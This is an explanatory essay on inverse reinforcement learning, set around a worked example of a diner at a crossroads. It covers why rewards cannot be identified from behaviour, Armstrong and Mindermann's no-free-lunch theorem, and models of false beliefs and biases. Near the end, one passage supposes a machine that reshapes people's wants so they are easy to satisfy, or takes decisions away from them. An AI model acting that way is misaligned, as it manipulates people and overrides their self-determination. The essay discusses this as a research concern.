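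Both reward functions make the surprise dish worth 1, so a diner with either one behaves identically, ordering it 62% of the time when β is 1. If the restaurant then runs out of x and always serves y, the surprise dish is still the better choice under the first reward function, but the sandwich is better under the second. A machine that learned from the diner's orders before the change has no evidence about which reward function to use.

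Writing the reward as r(s,a), with one number per action, only hides this problem. Both reward functions then give the surprise dish a reward of 1, and that number no longer applies once the odds change.

Two reward functions that fit the same behaviour can make opposite actions best when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where someone who steps right lands straight to the right, diagonally up or diagonally down, with equal chance. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any landing on the right, while another gives −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for landing diagonally. Each gives the negative of these values for the matching landings on the left. A step right is worth 1 on average under both. On a dry floor, where a step right always lands straight to the right, going right is better under the first function and going left is better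 under the second.

Shaping causes similar trouble when the discount factor changes. The impatient diner, with γ at 0.7, goes left for doughnuts. But the shaped rewards in the table above still make the right turn worth 9, so a machine that had learned them would send this diner the wrong way.

Skalse and Abate prove that the ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the reward function was learned. If the person is Boltzmann-rational or maximises causal entropy, every reward function that fits ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. This follows from Skalse and Abate's earlier theorem, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by scaling, shaping and redistribution. If the person is optimal, every reward function that fits still identifies the best policies, but it may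 rank the others in the wrong order.

They prove that in a new environment, the inferred reward may give the wrong policy as the best one. This can happen if the transition probabilities differ in a single state, or if the discount factor differs at all, provided that actions make some difference to where the person ends up. A small change in the environment can do as much damage as a large one, because the changes to the reward that behaviour doesn't reveal can be any size. For instance, if the side street has a potential of −100, turning right has a reward of −90 and the café meal 110, so the right turn is worth 9, as before. But if γ drops from 0.9 to 0.89, the right turn is worth 7.9, which is less than the left turn, although the real diner would still turn right.

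This is a worst case, and it doesn't show how often transfer fails in practice. Few algorithms would return a reward of −90 for walking into a street. But the behaviour is consistent with such a reward, so only the algorithm or further evidence can rule it out.

### Watching the same person in several environments

The same person's behaviour under different conditions is one source of further evidence. If the restaurant serves x only one time in four, the surprise dish is worth 1 under the first reward function, and the diner orders it 62% of the time. Under the second, it is worth 0.5 and the diner orders it 50% of the time. Choices observed at two different odds give two equations, which are enough to find the rewards for both dishes.

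Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, develop this idea for an optimal person whose reward depends only on the state they reach. They accept two limits that no experiment can remove. The scale and zero point of the rewards are arbitrary, and a person who is indifferent to everything could behave in any way, so indifference always remains a possible explanation. An experimenter who can design any environment can remove all the other ambiguity:

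1. Offer choices between pairs of states, and keep the winners until only the best state is left. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. Give the best state a reward of 1 and the worst a reward of 0.
3. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states.
4. Adjust the odds of each gamble according to the answer, and repeat. Each answer halves the range in which the state's reward can lie.

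One environment can test many states at once, so the method needs few of them. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven to narrow down the rest.

Amin and Singh acknowledge that real experimenters don't have this much control, and also consider one who can only put up walls in a maze. An agent that always takes the shortest path to one square may or may not also value a second. If the experimenter moves the walls so that the first square is 11 steps away and the second only 4, and the agent goes to the second, then it must value that square too. In simulations on a grid of 100 squares, one square had a reward of 10, five had 1 and the rest had 0. Even the best result from a single maze got at least one square's reward wrong by more than 5 on average. Their algorithm therefore chooses a series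 of mazes, each time picking the one guaranteed to eliminate the most remaining reward functions. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) takes this approach further, using several tasks to learn rewards that carry over to new ones. It notes that work on cooperative IRL, in which the person knows that the robot is learning, had covered only a single environment and so still left the rewards ambiguous.

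Cao and colleagues study a person who maximises causal entropy, with a reward for each state and action. They prove that two environments can be enough to recover the reward function up to a constant. The environments may differ in their transition probabilities, their discount factors or both, but they must differ enough. To state the condition, let w and w̃ be any two sets of numbers for the states, and use a tilde for everything that belongs to the second environment. Suppose that, for every state and action,

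w(s) − γ · Σ p(s′|s,a) · w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ · Σ p̃(s′|s,a) · w̃(s′)

The condition is that the two sides can be equal only if w or w̃ gives every state the same number. The left side is a shaping change that behaviour in the first environment can't reveal, and the right side is one that behaviour in the second can't reveal. The condition therefore means that adding a constant is the only change that stays hidden in both environments.

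In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn this into a computable test based on the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors. If only the discount factor differs, the test depends on how numbers can be assigned to the states so that, in every state, all the available actions lead to the same number on average. The environment passes if the only way to do this is to give every state the same number.

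The crossroads map passes this test. At the crossroads, one turn ends the evening and the other leads to the side street, so the end of the evening and the side street must have the same number. In the side street, going on ends the evening and turning back leads to the crossroads, so all three states must have the same number. An observer who watches the diner at two levels of patience can therefore tell the original rewards from the shaped ones. With γ at 0.7 and β at 1, a Boltzmann-rational diner turns right 27% of the time under the original rewards and 73% under the shaped ones.

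These results require that the person's rewards stay the same and that the observer know how the environments and discount factors differ. An observer can't set another person's patience, so changing the environment is usually more practical. The two environments must differ clearly, because otherwise small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the rewards. Cao's theorem also assumes that each action's reward is the same in both environments. This assumption fails for the surprise dish, whose average reward may change with the odds, so the observer has to find a separate reward for each outcome.

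Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments is enough to fully determine a person's rewards if the state includes something, such as the weather, that changes independently of everything else, including the person's actions. A diner might get an extra reward of 5 on every sunny evening wherever they eat, and their choices would never show it. This gap is harmless as long as nobody can control the weather.

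A machine that only has to act well in a new environment does not need to recover the person's rewards fully. Rolland and colleagues show that transfer is safe exactly when watching the person in the new environment would not narrow the rewards down further. They tested this in a grid where wind blew the agent about. After they had observed behaviour under four wind patterns, observing a fifth did not narrow the rewards down further. The rewards were still not fully identified, but they produced the best policy under a new wind pattern.

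### Assumptions about the reward function

An observer can also narrow the gap by restricting the set of possible reward functions. If the reward depends only on the state, one environment is enough to recover it up to a constant, provided that it passes the same test as for two discount factors. Assuming that the reward depends on a short list of features can also help. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm deciding how much to invest while its productivity changed for outside reasons, which makes an unrestricted reward function impossible to recover. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment, two environments were enough to identify it exactly. This works only if the list is right, because a feature that the analyst leaves out gets no weight.

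A prior is a softer restriction that makes some reward functions more probable than others without excluding any. More data usually make the prior matter less. But if two reward functions predict the same behaviour, every observation is equally probable under both, so their relative probability never changes. Suppose an observer initially considers the first reward function for the surprise dish three times as probable as the second. After a million orders from the old menu, the first is still three times as probable. When the restaurant serves only y, the machine therefore expects the dish to be worth 0.75 and chooses it over the sandwich. If the observer had started with even odds, the dish and the sandwich would be tied at 0.5.

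Priors can also help researchers choose what evidence to collect. Amin and Singh's algorithm can use a prior to pick the environment that would rule out the reward functions with the most total probability, rather than the largest number of reward functions.

A preference for small rewards, like the one built into Ng and Russell's method, is a modest-sounding prior that can still give the wrong answer. For the Boltzmann-rational diner at the crossroads, the smallest rewards that reproduce the diner's behaviour are 1.11 for going on to the café, −1.69 for turning back, and 0 for the other two actions. Someone with these rewards would favour the café however impatient they were, because doughnuts are worth nothing to them. The real diner favours doughnuts once γ falls below 0.8. Observing the diner on a few evenings when they were in a hurry could expose the mistake, but observing more evenings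 with γ at 0.9 would not.

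## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

Watching the diner in a hurry helps only an observer who already knows how the diner turns rewards into actions, and nobody knows that about a real person. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) conclude in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without this knowledge, behaviour alone puts no limit on what the person may want, and that favouring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

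### Every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is the "planner", a behavioural model that contains all of the person's skill, biases and errors. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R). They generously assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Any pair that produces this policy is compatible with the evidence.

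The no-free-lunch theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call the proof trivial. It works because it allows any rule at all to count as a planner, even one that ignores what the person wants. But more ordinary planners cause the same trouble. The diner's 80-20 split fixes only the product of β and the utility difference, at 1.39, so a negative β fits it too:

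| β | Café's utility minus doughnuts' utility |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 13.9 |
| −0.1 | −13.9 |
| −1 | −1.39 |

With β at −1, the diner prefers doughnuts but systematically fails to get them. They lose an average of 1.11 utility per evening, more than the 0.69 they would lose by tossing a coin. This account is strange, but it predicts the same 80-20 split as the ordinary one.

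If β is actually 1 but an assistant assumes it is −1, the assistant will book doughnuts every evening. The diner will lose 1.39 each time, compared with an average of 0.28 when they choose for themselves.

Observing the diner in more environments can settle some of the ordinary ambiguity in rewards, but it doesn't help separate preferences from mistakes. Someone who wants the opposite of R but always plans as if they wanted R will behave like someone who wants R in every environment. The earlier test with €5 and €6 doesn't help either. A diner who takes the larger sum in 95% of cases has a β of 2.94 if they want more money, and −2.94 if they want less. Most people do want more money, but the observer has to assume this before interpreting the test.

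### How much a machine could lose

Suppose a machine cannot determine what a person wants, so it looks for a policy that is reasonably safe whatever the person's preferences are. The policy's regret is the difference between the best possible value for that person and the value the policy achieves.

Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, for any policy the machine may follow, there is some reward function under which that policy's regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

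Let R be the reward function with the widest gap between its best possible value, B, and its worst, W. If the machine's policy achieves a value of v under R, its regret is B − v. Under the opposite reward function, −R, the policy achieves −v and the best possible value is −W, so its regret is v − W. The two regrets add up to B − W, the largest possible regret, so at least one of them is half of that or more.

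Suppose each option for a single dinner is worth between −1 and 1. If the café is worth −1 and doughnuts are worth 1, a machine that always books the café loses 2 compared with choosing the better option. A machine that tosses a coin loses 1 on average in that case, and no booking policy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

Since every reward function is compatible with the diner's behaviour, watching the diner can't rule out the one under which the machine's policy is bad. This result describes the worst case without estimating how likely it is. A NeurIPS reviewer (2018) objected that the theorem added little to what Everitt's team had already proved, and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasise their argument about simplicity instead.

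### Why simplicity does not rescue the inference

Scientists seldom worry about theorems of this kind, because they can usually choose the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The records of 100 evenings fit both the rule "80% café" and the rule "80% café until next Tuesday, then never again". We use the first because it is simpler, and simpler rules usually predict better. An observer might hope to choose a planner and reward function in the same way.

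Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They then construct three pairs that fit any policy but are useless as accounts of what someone wants. They call these pairs degenerate. For a diner who always turns right at the crossroads and goes on to the café, the pairs are:

| Planner | Reward function | The diner's mistakes |
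|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns "right, then go on" for any reward function | 0 for everything | none, because nothing matters |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for turning right and for going on, 0 for other actions | none, because every move is exactly what the diner wants |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for turning right and for going on, 0 for other actions | every move |

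The next step is to show that these pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be:

1. Take the shortest program that outputs a compatible pair (p, R), and call its length K bits.
2. Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. The program now outputs the policy π.
3. Add an instruction to build a degenerate pair from π. For the indifferent planner, this is "ignore the reward function and return π", together with a reward of 0.

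If the two instructions add at most c bits, each degenerate pair has a complexity of at most K + c, so no compatible pair is more than c bits simpler than a degenerate one.

A similar argument covers the possibility that the person wants the opposite of R. Let −p be the planner that reverses any reward function and then does what p would do. Given −R, it reverses the rewards back to R and returns π. So for any pair (p, R), including the true one, the pair (−p, −R) fits the behaviour equally well and takes only a few more bits to describe.

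Both results are proved for programming languages that can express these operations briefly. The condition matters because one can invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair takes pages to write. Ordinary languages aren't like this, but they differ in small ways. For example, in a language whose built-in search finds the lowest number instead of the highest, the anti-greedy planner may be shorter than the greedy one.

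Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising programs that take a long time to run does not help, because the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy itself. The result also holds for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs if the planner can read the program that computes the rewards. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it does not exclude a new pair that uses the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the greedy one in the rest.

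In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong points out that physics also has theories that make identical predictions, but this does no harm because someone who wants predictions can use either theory. The choice between R and −R does matter for a machine that has to serve the diner, because it would book a different dinner under each.

### The step that remains unproved

An observer may not choose a degenerate pair even if it is within c bits of the simplest pair, because each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability under the usual simplicity prior. If the true pair is the simplest and the degenerate pairs take 20 bits more, the true pair is about a million times as probable as each of them. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the claim that any reasonable pair, meaning one compatible with human judgements about rationality, is considerably more complex than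 the degenerate ones. They present it as an informal conjecture and give three arguments for it.

First, a reasonable pair must contain a great deal of detail about mistakes. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an effect known as anchoring. The planner must include the right size of this effect for each person and product, not just the general tendency, and account for the effect being stronger for chocolate than for wine.

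Knowing a person's policy doesn't settle which of their actions are mistakes. A 1984 study by Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about choices between gambles, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Anyone who splits a policy into a reasonable pair of preferences and decision process has to take a side in such disputes, which adds information that the policy doesn't contain.

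The third is that people have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and have not found one. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this is only an indication that none exists.

These arguments show that a reasonable pair is complex, but the conjecture holds only if it is more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour. Human behaviour is also extremely complex. If people act by combining something like preferences and planning, the shortest program for their behaviour might do the same, and the reasonable pair would then add almost no complexity. The dispute about the Allais paradox counts against this, because it is hard to see how a program that only has to reproduce people's choices would determine which choices were rational. The question is still open. The NeurIPS reviewer criticised the submitted version for assuming the extra complexity without justifying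 it, but found the authors' later explanation convincing.

The mirror-image pair is a problem whether or not the conjecture is true. Even if the reasonable pair is the simplest of all, its mirror image takes only a few more bits to describe, so the observer would be relying on that small difference to decide whether the diner loves or hates the café.

### What a perfect predictor would leave open

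Prediction of human choices has improved quickly. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, further trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on more than 10 million choices made by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments. In each experiment, they trained it on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. Its average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments, and it beat those models in all but one experiment. These losses mean that Centaur typically gave people's actual responses a probability of about 64%, while the specialised models gave them about 57%.

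Some of the remaining error may be impossible to remove. If the diner really chooses at random with odds of 4 to 1, even a perfect predictor has an average loss of 0.50. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on the same data. Some with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur on new participants, and larger models did very little better, which suggests they were near a ceiling. Larger models were clearly better on experiments unlike those in the training data, so there is still room to improve. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces a newer collection of experiments with 208,021 participants and a wider range of tasks.

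Suppose a successor could predict the diner perfectly. It would give a 10% chance of doughnuts on a still evening and 60% when the wind carries the smell to the crossroads. It would also predict that the diner will say "I wish I'd gone to the café" the next morning. The observer would then have the full policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann assumed at the start, but would still have to interpret it. The smell may make a doughnut worth more to the diner, as hunger does, or it may lead the diner to choose something they don't want. The morning remark seems to favour the second account, but the diner may only be saying what sounds respectable. The predictor would be equally accurate under either account.

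Oh and Gobet say that models like theirs explain nothing about how people choose, and recommend using them to estimate how predictable people are. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) criticise Centaur more strongly in *Not Even Wrong*, arguing that it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including impossible findings such as better memory for longer lists of words, and so is not a theory of the mind. They want a model with explicit mental mechanisms. We would learn more about the diner from such a model than from Centaur, for example whether the smell acts on memory or attention. But someone would still have to decide whether that effect changes what the diner wants or interferes with it.

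### Replies and normative assumptions

One reply is that very weak assumptions exclude the absurd cases. People are surely closer to perfectly rational than to perfectly anti-rational, so β is positive and the diner prefers the café. Some such assumption also seems necessary in practice. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Rohin Shah describes training a neural network to learn a simulated person's planner and reward function together. With no further assumptions, the learned reward function was no better than a random one. The method worked reasonably well when the planner started out close to optimal and then adjusted to the person's behaviour.

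This assumption excludes the anti-greedy pair but not the greedy one, which describes the diner as perfectly rational. It also doesn't resolve every case of opposite preferences. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and believe from his confidence that he has the four tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and Alice is rational under both. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help only if we assume that she wants the same thing in both games and acts sensibly on what she knows.

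There is also good reason to expect a compact model of a person to contain something like preferences. Suppose an observer has to describe the diner's routes on a thousand different maps. A short list of tastes and a general method for finding routes will do this in far fewer words than a thousand lists of turns. But the model's parts aren't labelled, and a degenerate pair can contain the whole model inside its planner or its reward function. An observer who looks inside the model still has to decide which part to treat as the preferences to serve. The same problem arises with trained neural networks.

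Some researchers try to explain apparent mistakes as the best use of limited time and brainpower, or as behaviour that suited the conditions in which humans evolved. This could narrow down the possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this seems extremely difficult in practice, and that the evolutionary version assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

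The most persuasive reply is that people infer each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. If a friend runs for a train and misses it, nobody concludes that the friend wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that their theorem applies to human observers too. If people succeed, they must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These can't come from observation alone. Examples include the assumptions that people are nearly rational and that regret the next morning is sincere.

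This answer is right about the logic, and it makes the practical problem look less hopeless than the theorem does, because a few assumptions that most people share might be enough to separate preferences from mistakes.

Researchers can also supply the missing information as data. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) accept the impossibility result and train a model on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. The model can then learn how people's mistakes relate to their aims, as long as new people behave like those in the examples. The known rewards serve as a normative assumption, since someone had to establish them by other means.

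The choice of assumption matters most when a machine can influence the person. Suppose an advert leads people to buy a product. We could assume that the buyers are still rational and the advert has changed what they want, or that their wants are the same and the advert has overridden their judgement. A machine that uses the first assumption can satisfy people by changing their wants to ones that are easy to satisfy. The second assumption is also dangerous, because a machine with a confident estimate of what an irrational person wants can increase that person's reward by taking decisions away from them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet capture self-determination.

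### The comparison with Hume

The philosopher David Hume argued that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that only describe what is. Armstrong and Mindermann call their theorem an instance of this gap, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". They also put the point in terms of probability. To work out how likely a policy is under a given reward function, an observer has to average over the possible planners:

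P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

The sum runs over all planners, and P(p) is how probable each planner was to begin with. Without P(p), the calculation can't start.

The two arguments have the same form, since each shows that a conclusion needs a premise of another kind, but their subjects differ. The diner's preference for the café seems to be a fact about the diner, and it doesn't imply that anyone ought to book the café. An observer who knew the diner's reward function for certain would still need an ethical premise before acting on it. If preferences are facts about people, the theorem shows that behaviour doesn't provide enough evidence to identify them, and studying the diner's brain might provide more.

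The comparison is closer if calling a choice a mistake is partly a judgement about how the person should have chosen. Two observers could agree on everything that happened in the diner's brain at the crossroads when the smell arrived, and still disagree about whether choosing the doughnut was a pleasure or a mistake.

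## Allowing for false beliefs, biases and learning

An observer who accepts some normative assumptions can build them into the behavioural model. Researchers have done this for people with false beliefs, people with a known bias, people whose bias must be learned from data, and people who are still learning what they like. The impossibility theorem implies that each of these models needs an assumption that doesn't come from behaviour.

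### False beliefs about the world

Suppose the café is shut tonight. The diner turns right at the crossroads, sees the closed sign from the side street and comes back for doughnuts. The observer thinks the café meal is equally likely to be worth 10 or 6 to this diner. Doughnuts are worth 8 either way, and as before γ is 0.9 and β is 1.

| What the diner believed at the crossroads | Chance of turning right, café worth 10 | Chance of turning right, café worth 6 |
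|---|---|---|
| the café is open | 73% | 18% |
| the café is shut | 18% | 18% |

An observer who assumes that the diner knew the café was shut learns nothing about their tastes from this walk, because it would be equally unlikely whether or not the café was their favourite. If the observer instead gives an 80% chance that the diner thought the café was open, then seeing the walk leads them to raise that probability to 91%, and the probability that the café is the favourite from 50% to 78%.

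Cognitive scientists developed this kind of inference to explain how people understand each other. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, proposed that observers work backwards from actions using a model of how people plan. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, extended the idea to beliefs. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, added what the person can see. For a single action, their model is:

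P(mental state, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new beliefs, desires) · P(new beliefs | percepts, old beliefs) · P(percepts | situation) · P(old beliefs, desires, situation)

The last term is the observer's prior. The model computes what the person could see from their line of sight and updates the person's beliefs by Bayes' rule. It then treats the person's choices as those of a Boltzmann-rational agent with a small penalty for each step.

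To test the model, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a hungry student looking for a food truck. In one, the student sees a Korean truck from the office door, walks past it to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there and returns to the Korean one. Participants judged that the student liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although that truck wasn't on campus. The table shows the correlation between each model's answers and people's average judgements across 73 such scenes, where 1 is perfect agreement.

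| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking has no cost | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Rules of thumb about the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

When Baker and colleagues averaged the scenes within seven basic types, the full model's correlations rose to 0.97 for desires and 0.91 for beliefs. Leaving out false beliefs also made the model worse at judging desires, as it did for the diner. The rules of thumb matched the full model on beliefs, but they had ten weights fitted to people's answers. In a second experiment, where people used someone's path to work out where hidden food carts were, the rules' correlation was only 0.61, compared with 0.91 for the full model.

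These figures measure agreement with human observers, not accuracy, because the student is a triangle on a screen and has no real taste in food. The model assumes that people act sensibly on what they believe. The researchers left out five scenes that no rational student could have produced, so the test didn't show how the model handles people who act irrationally.

### False beliefs about a machine

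People can also be wrong about what their own actions do. In a simulation by Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, a user presses a button to go left, but the button moves them down. An observer who assumes that the user understands the controls may conclude that they want to go down. Reddy and colleagues avoid this mistake as follows:

1. Watch the user attempt several tasks whose rewards are already known.
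2. Find the beliefs about the controls under which the user's actions would have been nearly optimal. The behavioural model is maximum causal entropy, with the believed transition probabilities in place of the real ones.
3. Keep those beliefs fixed, and use them to infer what the user wants in a new task.

The second step needs more than one task. If the user only tries to reach one target, their actions fit the belief that every button leads straight to it. Several targets rule this out, because the same beliefs have to explain all the attempts. Researchers can also assume that the user expects each button to have an effect that one of the buttons really has.

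In a simulated grid world with scrambled buttons, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover good rewards, but it succeeded once it used the learned beliefs. Estimating beliefs and rewards together, without any known rewards, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Reddy and colleagues looked for settings of the game's physics that would explain how people played, and found that people acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. They then built an assistant that calculated where each key press would have taken the craft in the slower game, and chose the action that would bring it closest to that point in the real game. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often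 (p < 0.0001 for both). Players' actions rose from 18 a minute to 84, and the craft's average speed fell by 30%. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

The estimated beliefs were useful for helping people, but the players may not have held them. Someone who understood the game perfectly but had slow reactions would also play as if it ran more slowly. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may instead know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The study with real players also didn't test preference inference, because the researchers had set the goal.

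### Looking for beliefs in neural activity

Inverse rational control applies similar reasoning to animals. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020), by Zhengwei Wu, Xaq Pitkow and colleagues, assumes that an animal takes the best actions given its own understanding of the task. Baylor College of Medicine gives the example of a hunter who acts on a belief that many prey are nearby. If the belief is false, the hunter's behaviour is rational but suboptimal.

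The method has three steps:

1. Find the internal model and reward function that make the animal's actions most probable.
2. Calculate what the animal would believe at each moment if it reasoned correctly within that internal model.
3. Look for patterns of neural activity that represent those beliefs.

In Baylor College of Medicine's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts*, Pitkow describes how the researchers check the last step. If the calculated beliefs and the brain's representations of them change in parallel, the researchers are more confident that they have captured the computation. A similar check could help explain the diner's 20 doughnut evenings, since neural activity that tracked the chance of the café being open would support the false-belief account.

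The demonstration, however, used an artificial neural network. Pitkow explains that the researchers trained it on a foraging task, inferred its beliefs from its behaviour and then recovered the neural properties that implemented them. *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques* provides related evidence from real animals, using recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that decided for themselves when and where to look for food. The neural activity contained a compact representation of the task, which predicted the monkeys' next choices better than the true state of the task did. We would expect this if the monkeys acted on their own estimates of the situation, but it doesn't show which rewards they were using those estimates to pursue.

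### Temptation and hyperbolic discounting

Someone may have correct beliefs and still fail to follow their plan. Evans and colleagues model this with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its face value, where k sets how impatient the person is. With the ordinary discount factor γ, every extra step shrinks a reward by the same proportion, so a person who prefers the later of two rewards will still prefer it when the earlier one is close. A hyperbolic curve is steep at first and then flattens, so the person can switch to preferring the earlier reward as it gets close.

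Suppose the diner lives nine steps from the crossroads and k is 1. The café meal is worth 10 and doughnuts are worth 8. The diner can have doughnuts on reaching the crossroads, or the café meal one step later. A queue at the doughnut shop adds a wait of two steps on 80 of the 100 evenings, and there is no queue on the other 20.

| Where the diner is | Café | Doughnuts with a queue | Doughnuts without a queue |
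|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 10/11 = 0.91 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| At the crossroads | 10/2 = 5.0 | 8/3 = 2.7 | 8/1 = 8.0 |

The diner leaves home every evening wanting the café. On the 80 evenings with a queue they go to the café, and on the 20 evenings without one they give in to temptation. This explanation accounts for all 100 choices without random errors, even though the diner values the café meal more throughout.

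The final choices alone don't establish this explanation. An impatient diner, with ordinary discounting and γ at 0.7, would also choose doughnuts only when there was no queue. At the crossroads, they would value the café at 7, doughnuts without a queue at 8 and doughnuts with a queue at 3.9. But if both diners knew there was no queue, the impatient diner would want doughnuts from the moment they left home, whereas the tempted diner would still want the café. A second doughnut shop nearer home would reveal the difference. The impatient diner would go straight to it, while the tempted diner would walk past the turning and give in later. The map that Evans and colleagues used has a second shop for this reason.

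The diner in the table is what Evans and colleagues call "naive", because they expect to feel the same way at the crossroads as they do at home. A "sophisticated" diner knows that they will give in. If they also know that there is no queue, they compare the doughnuts, worth 0.80 from home, with taking a detour to the café that avoids the shop. They take the detour if it is one step longer, which makes the café worth 10/12 = 0.83, but settle for doughnuts if it is two steps longer, which makes the café worth only 0.77.

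Evans and colleagues infer preferences by starting with a prior over the person's tastes, beliefs, impatience, random errors and type (naive, sophisticated or neither), then applying Bayes' rule to the person's whole path. They include beliefs because a false belief can look like self-control. Someone who takes the long way round to the café may be avoiding doughnuts, or may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was shut.

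In one example, a character goes to the doughnut shop twice and takes the long way round to the café once. The model gives a 59% probability that the character prefers the café. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54% thought the character preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. This result is compatible with an even split, so it is weak evidence that people reason like the model, but it does suggest that they don't simply count visits.

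The model makes the normative assumption that the undiscounted value represents what the person wants. But the diner at the crossroads might say that they want a doughnut now, and the calculation gives no reason to favour their preference at home over this one.

### When a bias reveals more

The tempted diner's behaviour also limits how much the café can be worth to them. If doughnuts are worth 8, the café must be worth more than 8.8, because the diner chooses it at home, and less than 16, because they give in at the crossroads. A perfect planner who always went to the café would reveal only a lower limit, about 8.9 with γ at 0.9.

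Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, study how general this effect is. They start from the equation behind the crossroads table, which describes a perfect planner, and change one part at a time to produce different biases:

| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| maximum over actions | better actions become more likely instead of certain | random errors |
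| transition probabilities | likely results, or good ones, seem more certain than they are | illusion of control, optimism |
| reward | losses count for more than gains | loss aversion |
| present plus future reward | only the largest reward counts | judging an experience by its peak |
| discount factor | the person looks only a few steps ahead, or discounts hyperbolically | short-sightedness |

The researchers simulated people with each bias in 20 small, randomly generated decision problems, and gave the observer the correct model of the bias. For every bias except loss aversion, at least one strength of the bias let the observer infer the rewards better than it could from a perfect planner's behaviour. This test favours finding that biases help, because the researchers could pick the best strength afterwards, and many other strengths made inference worse.

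An example with a simulated car shows why a bias can help. A driver merges into traffic, and an observer tries to infer which of four reward functions the driver has. The log loss here is the average of −ln of the probability that the observer gives to the true reward function. Giving all four equal probability results in a log loss of 1.386.

| Steps the driver looks ahead | Log loss | Information gained |
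|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

The driver who looks seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever they want, so the observer learns almost nothing. The short-sighted drivers leave the road to overtake if they care enough about speed, and otherwise merge. The amounts of information closely match this account. Splitting four equally likely reward functions into two pairs gives 0.693 nats, and separating one from the other three gives 0.562 nats.

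Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. Like teaching demonstrations in cooperative IRL, this would sacrifice some performance to communicate more about the person's preferences, though it could be dangerous on a real road. The benefit also depends on the observer knowing which bias the person has, since assuming the wrong one can be worse than making no inference.

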